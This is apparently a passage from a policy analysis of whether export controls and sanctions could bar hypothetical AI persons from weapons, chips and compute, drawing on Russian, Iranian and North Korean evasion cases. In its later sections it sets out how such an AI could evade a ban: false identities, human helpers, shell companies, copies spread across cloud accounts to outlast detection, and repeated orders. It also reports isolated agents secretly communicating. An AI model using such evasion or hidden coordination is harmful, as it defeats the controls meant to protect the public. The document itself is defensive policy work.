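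A marking shows who made a chip but not how it reached Russia. To trace its route, investigators use Russian customs records, which name the sender and buyer of each shipment. Reuters found more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components between the invasion and the end of May 2022, according to the campaign group B4Ukraine. The evidence linking a shipment to a weapon is usually circumstantial. The records may show that a trading firm imported thousands of a certain chip, but not that one ended up in a particular missile. They also don't prove that anyone broke the law, since many common components were not under export control at the time.

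*Silicon Lifeline*, an August 2022 study by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. It identified at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of them apparently from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). The researchers were hopeful. RUSI's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* (2022) quotes one of them, Jack Watling, as saying that without these components Russia could not replace the weapons it had used.

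By January 2024 Ukrainian investigators had catalogued 2,797 components. The catalogue has grown partly because they have examined more weapons, so its size is a poor measure of how much Russia imports. The makers' nationalities are more informative. American companies accounted for 70 percent of the components in the RUSI study. In the 2024 catalogue they accounted for 72 percent, and Chinese companies for only 4 percent. Russia was evidently still getting Western parts and had not found good substitutes.

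### Russia's imports before and after the controls

In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, most of them from the Kyiv School of Economics, used customs records to measure Russia's imports of "battlefield goods". These are 45 categories of product that Western governments consider especially important to Russia's arms makers. Imports averaged $1.04 billion a month from January 2021 to February 2022. They fell to $565 million a month from March to July 2022, then recovered. In the first ten months of 2023 they averaged $932 million a month, only 10 percent less than before the controls.

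Even the 10 percent may overstate the decline, because Russia stocked up before the invasion. It imported $1.59 billion of these goods a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the pre-war monthly average was just under $0.9 billion, slightly less than in 2023. Compared with that average, Russia bought about $2.1 billion more in the three months of stockpiling and about $1.6 billion less in the five months after the invasion. If it had stocked the right goods, its factories may hardly have run short. Legislators could prevent AI persons from stockpiling before a ban by starting it on the day they first gain the right to own property.

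Bilousova and colleagues also traced the goods Russia imported in 2023 from producer to border. Companies based in countries with export controls were responsible for at least 44 percent of them. Factories in those countries had made 21 percent, sellers there had handled 10 percent, and 5 percent had left for Russia from there. Customs officers in those countries therefore had little chance of stopping most of the trade, and the companies that designed the parts were often several sales away from the Russian buyer.

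Newer figures look better for the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the value of these imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period, and that about 75 percent of the remainder came from China. But Russian customs records have been incomplete since 2023, so these estimates rely on reports from Russia's trading partners. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail, and other countries have reason to conceal sales that might bring sanctions. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge in an earlier edition of the tracker that the method undercounts evasion. Imports have probably fallen by less than half, though they may be lower than in 2023.

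*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that imports of sanctioned products in general fell by 27 percent, but it found no fall in imports of the critical components used directly in weapons. Imports of those components from countries friendly to Russia rose relative to other goods. The controls still reduced the revenue of companies that had imported goods before the war that were later sanctioned, by about 14 percent relative to other firms, and companies with military contracts also shrank.

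Governments can close particular supply routes. India's exports to Russia of goods such as electronic components and navigation equipment were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023, and $137 million in August 2024. They fell to $7 million in September, after an American warning to Indian banks. But Livingstone (2026) reports in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* that Russia can replace its intermediaries almost as quickly as governments sanction them.

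### What the parts cost

Researchers disagree about how much the controls have raised prices. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) covers strategic products, a list that closely matches the battlefield goods. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) covers sanctioned goods more broadly, and *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) summarises its results. The table compares these estimates with two others.

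| Source | Comparison | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods from countries without sanctions, before and after February 2022 | 122 percent increase |
| Korhonen and Simola | Sanctioned goods from China, 2021 and 2024 | 87 percent increase |
| Korhonen and Simola | Sanctioned goods from other countries, 2021 and 2024 | 9 percent increase |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | China's prices for Russia and for its other customers, 2025 | About 300 percent higher for Russia |
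| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia's prices from all suppliers and world prices, most of the war | Less than 50 percent higher for Russia |
| Egorov and colleagues | Sanctioned and other products, before and after the invasion | No clear difference |

Only part of the 300 percent figure is due to the controls, since Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. The low figures may understate the harm, because if Russian buyers switch to worse parts, the average price can stay flat while they get less for their money. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that for strategic goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions, roughly half of the extra cost came from freight and insurance and half from sellers charging more.

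Higher prices reduce Russia's purchases by less when Russia increases its spending. The price of Chinese ball bearings doubled between 2021 and 2024, but Russia spent 76 percent more on them, so the quantity fell by only 13 percent. A Western official quoted by UNITED24 Media argued that raising a good's price by 80 percent almost halves what Russia can buy, but this is true only if Russia's budget is fixed.

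Electronics can also be a small part of a weapon's cost. Suppose a drone costs $50,000, including $5,000 of foreign electronics. A 122 percent markup on the electronics adds $6,100, or 12 percent, to the cost of the drone, which a government at war will usually pay.

### Why the supply continues

Many of the parts are ordinary. The same RM-48U missile contained Texas Instruments microcontrollers from a family that manufacturers use to control electric motors and power supplies. Such chips cost a few dollars and sell in very large numbers, so a distributor has little reason to investigate each buyer. If it sells ten million chips a month, a front company that buys 10,000 of them accounts for a tenth of one percent of its sales.

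National statistics have the same problem. Even before the war, Russia bought only a tiny share of the battlefield goods exported by the countries that now restrict them. China buys so much that Risinger and colleagues consider re-exports to Russia impossible to detect in the totals.

Controls work better on goods with fewer makers. Russia has had lasting trouble replacing the advanced integrated circuits it used to buy mainly through the Netherlands. Hong Kong became the largest source but sold Russia much less than Dutch suppliers had. Russia replaced European bearings and optical parts fairly easily, with help from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.

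Delays have been short where investigators can measure them. Russia's imports of battlefield goods recovered within about six months of the invasion. The chips dated March 2026 went from factory to wreckage in eight months at most, including the time Russia needed to build and launch the drone. Penalties for careless sellers have also been small. YAC News reports that the US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million since January 2025 over exports to Russia.

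Russia's arms output has grown despite the controls. Ukrainian government estimates put missile production capacity at about 50 a month in 2022 and 115 by the end of 2023. Russia was also spending far more on the war, so these figures can't show how many missiles it would have built with free access to parts. But given this growth, Watling's hope of permanently weakening Russia's arsenal has not come true.

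### Iran's drones

Iran has faced a nearly complete American trade embargo since 1995, so its arms makers have had much longer to adapt. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian investigators had taken 52 components from one Iranian-made Shahed-136 attack drone in 2022 and attributed 40 of them to American companies. Iran had built enough of these drones to supply Russia as well as itself.

Russia then began making Shahed drones at home. Ukraine's air force counted 108 drones launched against the country in January 2023 and 623 in December, according to Bilousova and colleagues. Russia's Geran series, which began with the Shahed design, still depends on imports. h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reports that Ukraine counted more than 46 foreign components in the Geran-4 and more than 115 in the newer Geran-5.

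The evidence on Iran is more limited than the evidence on Russia. It shows that Western parts reached Iranian factories after decades of sanctions, but not how many drones Iran would have made without the sanctions. The embargo may have pushed Iranian engineers towards simple designs that use parts anyone can buy. If so, it limited what each drone could do but made the supply of parts harder to stop.

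### Finished weapons

Guided missiles have few makers, and nearly all their buyers are governments. American arms manufacturers must register with the State Department and need its approval for most exports. Foreign buyers of major equipment must promise in writing not to pass it on without permission. A private company that asked to buy a missile would attract attention even if it were not on any list.

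The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that finished weapons enter Russia only in very limited volumes and niche categories. These low imports are weak evidence that arms embargoes work, because Russia makes most of its own weapons. When it wanted more, it got drones from Iran and shells and missiles from North Korea. Both governments were already under heavy sanctions and had political reasons to help. An AI person would probably have no allied government to supply it.

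Rules on domestic weapons ownership would need more attention. American law lets companies and trusts own some heavily regulated weapons, including certain machine guns. In 2016 the government began requiring fingerprints, photographs and background checks from the people who direct such a company or trust. An AI could not provide fingerprints, but a company it ran could name a human director, which is another reason for the ban to include a control test.

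### What an AI person could still buy

A ban on finished arms would mostly add one more question to checks that sellers and officials already do. It would work least well for small arms, which have many makers and a large second-hand market. It would also miss civilian products that someone could turn into weapons, such as camera drones.

A ban extended to drone parts or general electronics would have the same weaknesses that Russia's suppliers have exploited, and an AI person might need far fewer parts than an army does. Parts for 100 drones at $5,000 each, for example, would cost $500,000, less than a hundredth of one percent of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023. Even with a 122 percent markup, the order would cost $1.11 million, which a rich AI person could afford, and it would be too small to show up in trade statistics. A ban on general electronics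 would also make it hard for AI persons to do ordinary business, since nearly every machine contains some.

Governments could instead restrict the few ingredients that turn a machine into a weapon. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has similarly asked allies to restrict Russia's access to roughly 110 materials used to make missiles. For AI persons, the obvious candidates are military explosives, warheads and rocket motors. These have far fewer sellers than microcontrollers, and many of those sellers already need licences. An AI person could still get the electronics for 100 drones, but arming them would be harder.

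## Would AI persons be easier or harder to exclude than human targets?

AI persons would probably be harder than human targets to recognise but easier to cut off. They could copy themselves, run many companies at once and produce convincing documents. But they would need compute constantly, leave records on other firms' systems, and depend on people or machines to receive physical goods. A ban would therefore work better against an AI person that wanted a large, steady supply of compute than against one that needed a single purchase.

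### North Korea's remote workers

The closest existing parallel is a North Korean scheme in which people under sanctions earn money online using other people's names. In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. After the pandemic closed the country's borders, North Korea turned to remote work. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for RUSI, describes thousands of North Korean IT workers, working mostly from China, Russia and Southeast Asia, who take jobs with companies around the world. American officials estimated in 2022 that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year.

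North Korean IT workers apply for jobs under stolen or purchased identities. Helpers in the United States keep the employers' laptops running so that the workers seem to be logging in from there, and other helpers convert the wages into cryptocurrency and pass them on. One American went to prison for helping workers get jobs at 309 companies. The schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, and the North Korean government reportedly keeps most of the wages. Screening by name doesn't stop this, because the borrowed name often belongs to a real person who is not on a sanctions list.

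OFAC has responded by sanctioning people and companies connected to the workers. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports designations on 8 July, 24 July and 27 August 2025. The second round included a North Korean trading company and an associate, Kim Se Un (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK’s Weapons Programs*). In March 2026 OFAC sanctioned six more people and two companies. One of the six had probably lent Kim an identity for opening bank accounts, and another had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans.

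In October, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned another ten people and one organisation. Two of the people were Russians, each accused of laundering about $3.5 million for a company on the March list (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Together with the $2.5 million from March, these sums are a little over 1 percent of the estimated $800 million that the schemes earned in 2024 alone. That estimate predates both rounds of sanctions, so it can't show whether they worked.

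An AI person buying forbidden goods would need similar help, such as a human name for the order and an address for the delivery. Helpers may not be hard to find. The FBI has warned that North Korea offers low-income Americans freelance work hosting laptops or attending interviews in someone else's place. But helpers are the easiest people for investigators to arrest. In October 2026 the Justice Department disrupted dozens of sites in Texas where helpers kept the laptops, and arrested two people. In April two other Americans were sentenced for their part in a scheme that earned North Korea more than $5 million.

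### What AI has added so far

Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which AI helps with particular tasks, from AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs a whole scheme. Only AI-assisted evasion is well documented. North Korean workers have used AI to write cover letters and résumés, invent online personas and disguise their faces during video interviews. The Treasury added some official support with its October 2026 listing, saying that the organisation it named had helped workers use AI when applying for jobs.

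The evidence on Iran is much thinner. Arnold writes that Iran is also developing and using AI models for sanctions evasion, but the Iranian cases in the study involve cryptocurrency, middlemen and mislabelled goods, not AI.

Most of the rest is forecast. Arnold expects AI to manage large networks of shell companies and to reroute money as the authorities respond. In June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, called the evidence on AI "too nascent to draw conclusions". Some warnings have no evidence behind them. Shaheen and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, list six ways AI may help people evade sanctions and disclose that they got the list by asking an AI.

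The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence against the forecasts. Arnold finished the research in November 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. Successful evasion also tends to go unrecorded.

### Copies, companies and paperwork

People can already hide a customer behind hundreds of companies without AI. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* describes a Kremlin-backed payments firm that uses hundreds of intermediaries to keep its Russian customers' names out of the payment chain. AI could reduce the number of people involved. If one clerk could look after ten companies, a network of 300 would need 30 clerks, any of whom might make a mistake or talk to the police. An AI person could do the same work with copies of itself.

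Investigators often find evasion networks through the networks' mistakes. In Arnold's example, UN investigators noticed errors in the registration papers of the tanker *Koti* and followed them to networks they had not known about. An AI might make fewer such errors, but it might also repeat the same habits across hundreds of documents, which would give investigators a different kind of clue.

Arrests would do less damage to a network of AIs than to a human one. When police arrest the person who runs a smuggling route, the rest of the network may need months to replace that person's contacts and regain trust. A copy of an AI could take over at once if it had access to the same accounts and records. However, a corrupt warehouse manager who trusted one broker might still refuse to deal with a replacement, human or AI.

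Sellers also could not assume that separate accounts belonged to separate buyers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. A seller might see 50 modest orders that all came from one large buyer, which makes the problem of thick identity harder in practice.

### Compute, records and hands

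A human whose accounts are frozen can live with relatives for years, but an AI person stops running without a computer, so it has to keep finding someone willing to host it. Governments could use this dependence by requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to run a network of agents, as Arnold recommends.

Copying weakens this advantage. With the earlier 10 percent monthly chance of discovery, one hidden account has a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. If the AI person keeps copies in ten accounts and providers discover each one independently, at least one lasts the year 96 percent of the time, though on average about seven of the ten are lost. The ban would therefore be fairly good at reducing the AI person's compute but poor at shutting the AI person down completely. It would work better if finding one account led investigators to the others,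 for example because the same person had paid for them all.

An AI that rents servers and pays through banks is also vulnerable because it leaves records at every step, but no single firm holds them all. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The company that runs the model may hold the instructions, and the data centre may have records only of how busy its machines were. An AI person running on its own hardware could decide what to log.

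Privacy law makes these records harder to combine. In Arnold's example, a bank in Singapore can't train its detection software on the transactions of a bank in London. Arnold suggests a legal exemption that would let banks pool transaction data only to train such software, with names replaced by codes. Another proposal is a circuit breaker that would freeze a payment for human review if, for instance, it passed through ten countries in ten seconds. That would remove some of an AI's speed advantage, though an AI could avoid the freeze by moving money more slowly.

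An AI person would need people or machines to receive physical goods. Someone has to sign for servers, plug them in and replace the parts that fail. Robots could do some of this, but they have owners and need maintenance too. An AI person would need the most physical help with weapons, less with purchased chips and almost none with rented compute.

### Why sanctions depend on frightened firms

North Korea does not pay fines to OFAC, and most of the people on the March 2026 list will probably never be tried in an American court, so the threats that matter are those aimed at everybody else. When the Treasury announced the list, it repeated its usual warnings that people can be penalized even if they were not at fault, and that foreign banks can lose their correspondent accounts.

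*BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations* (Appel, 2026) reports the Treasury's October 2026 action against Bank of America. Only about $11 million of the $1.21 billion was for OFAC, which enforces sanctions, according to the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 13, 2026*, 2026). Banks therefore have more to fear from the wider anti-money-laundering rules. A ban on AI persons enforced only through sanctions penalties would lack most of that pressure.

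Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Citi Fine Warns Firms To Stress-Test Sanctions Controls* conclude from Citibank's fine that British authorities, too, will punish serious breaches even if nobody meant to break the rules. According to PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026), new US Treasury guidance means that a firm's sanctions risk may also come from a bank in the payment chain that the firm did not choose.

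The threat of sanctions would deter cloud companies, chip distributors and banks from selling to a barred buyer, whether that buyer was a human or an AI. It would work less well on small resellers with few assets. As sellers hand more of their business to AI agents, the threat would have to target whoever is in charge of the agent, because the agent itself has no bank account to lose.

### Who is liable when an AI agent deals with a barred party?

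Existing American law does not hold AI agents themselves responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (2026), by Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues at the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, examines who would be responsible instead. In its hypothetical case, an agent making a routine payment for an American company sends a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, to a wallet linked to Iran's central bank.

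They expect the authorities to ask who controlled the payment, who knew or could have known about the risk, and who benefited. Control includes funding the wallet, setting the agent's permissions and having the power to block a transfer. On this approach, the company that deployed the agent is the most likely to be liable. The wallet provider may also be liable if it approves transactions or fails to screen them, and the stablecoin issuer may be liable if it can freeze the money, as Tether did with about $344 million in wallets linked to the central bank. Developers of code that nobody can change or control are the least likely to be liable.

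Civil liability is strict, so the company's ignorance would be no defence. In a criminal case, if the company knows that its agent deals with poorly vetted parties and deliberately avoids screening them, prosecutors may treat this wilful blindness as knowledge. Enzer and colleagues advise companies to screen each payment before it goes through and to have the agent stop and ask a human when something looks wrong. They were writing before the first enforcement action of this kind, so their analysis is a prediction.

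An AI agent's speed can make its mistakes expensive for the company using it. If an agent sent 1,000 payments of $10 to a blocked party before anyone noticed, the company could in theory owe $378 million for $10,000 of trade, based on the 2025 maximum of about $378,000 per violation. OFAC would almost certainly settle for far less, but the possibility gives companies a good reason to limit what their agents can do unsupervised.

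The same approach would work for a human-owned distributor whose sales agent sold chips to a barred AI person. It works less well if the seller is an AI person. Suppose one AI person runs a lawful business reselling small amounts of compute and secretly sells a large amount to another. The seller controlled the sale, knew about it and benefited from it, so it is liable, but it may own very little, and there may be no human to collect from instead. Legislators could require anyone who resells compute to post a bond or have a guarantor who can pay the penalty.

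### AI on the seller's side

Sellers can use AI too. Most screening software relies on fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two names look. This causes many false alarms, because different names can look alike and the same name can have several spellings. The Federal Reserve working paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) tested whether language models could do better. Allen and Hatfield took 689 names and addresses of organisations on OFAC's lists and made four versions of each. Some versions were the same party written differently, and others were a different party with a similar name.

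The larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and detected 11 percent more true matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower. Sending them only the uncertain cases cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy. This approach might suit a firm opening a few hundred accounts a day better than one checking millions of payments.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) is a larger test, with 756,000 pairs of records that human analysts had labelled as referring to the same party or to different ones. A conventional rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent, and the best language models scored 98 to 99 percent.

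Doing well on pairs doesn't guarantee that the whole process works. For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) invented 12,200 bank customers, including 1,200 based on people on the British and EU lists. A name search picked out possible matches, and three language models then decided which ones a human should review. The search missed 31 percent of the listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so they never reached the models.

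The models wrongly cleared between 1.5 and 2.2 percent of the listed people who reached them. A simple rule based on dates of birth missed none, once Huyut had excluded 21 customers whose test data contained an error. But the models sent fewer innocent customers for further review, between 0.6 and 16.9 per 1,000, against 24.4 for the rule. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only alongside a fixed date check and should refer every doubt about a name to a human.

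AI persons have no dates of birth, and an AI buying under a human's name would give the human's. Better name matching would therefore mainly help sellers identify AI persons' known companies and helpers. If AI persons had to carry certificates from a public registry, sellers could look them up exactly and would not need fuzzy matching. Sellers would still have to rely on behaviour to detect AIs posing as humans. Arnold cites Project Hertha, a Bank for International Settlements experiment in which AI models were 26 percent better at identifying kinds of criminal behaviour they had not seen before. That is encouraging, but the models were looking for financial crime. An AI person ordering servers through a human might pay its bills on time and look like any other good customer.

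### One sale or many

The earlier calculation for 200 banks and three chip suppliers is a case of a general formula. If a barred buyer approaches *n* sellers, and each independently has a probability *q* of selling to it, by mistake or for money, the chance that at least one of them sells is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 1 percent, this chance is about 5 percent with five sellers and about 87 percent with 200, as with the banks. To lower the chance to 5 percent with 200 sellers, each would have to sell to a barred buyer in only about one of every 3,900 attempts.

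Real sellers' decisions are correlated, because many use the same sanctions lists and screening software. Suppose all 200 rely perfectly on one list, and the list has a 1 percent chance of missing the buyer. Each seller still has a 1 percent chance of selling, but they all sell or all refuse together, so the chance that at least one sells is also 1 percent, instead of the 87 percent for independent sellers.

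An AI person could undo much of this by applying under new names. If each false identity has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the list, 200 identities bring the chance of success back to 87 percent. A human smuggler can do this too, but would need much more time and probably more accomplices. In Huyut's results, the three models missed listed people for different reasons, which suggests that sellers using different software would make different mistakes. A patient buyer could look for a seller whose software misses it. Using different software helps keep the buyer out only if a seller that spots it warns the others.

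The difference between one sale and many matters because some harms grow with volume. Suppose each of the 200 sellers has 500 chips. Whether they decide independently or share a list, an average of two sell their chips to the barred buyer, so it gets 1,000 of the 100,000 chips. A ban that lets through 1 percent is still mostly effective if the danger comes from training a very large model or building a fleet of drones. Even the chip controls on China, which let through a far larger share, may have reduced the total number of chips the country obtained.

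Other harms need only one successful purchase. The clearest example is a weapon that could kill thousands of people by itself, and there the difference between 1 percent and 87 percent is what matters. Compute can belong to either group. An AI person that wants to match a major laboratory needs many sellers over a long time, while one that wants a few hundred chips to run hidden copies of itself may need only one order.

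Persistence makes single purchases harder to prevent. An AI person that approaches five sellers every month for a year makes 60 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the AI has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Governments could respond by requiring sellers to report the orders they refuse. Suppose each refusal has a 10 percent chance of leading investigators to the buyer and permanently ending its attempts. The AI's chance of ever succeeding would then be about 9 percent, even with no limit on how long it could keep trying. But investigators would have to trace the order to the AI behind it, because closing one false account would not stop the AI from opening another.
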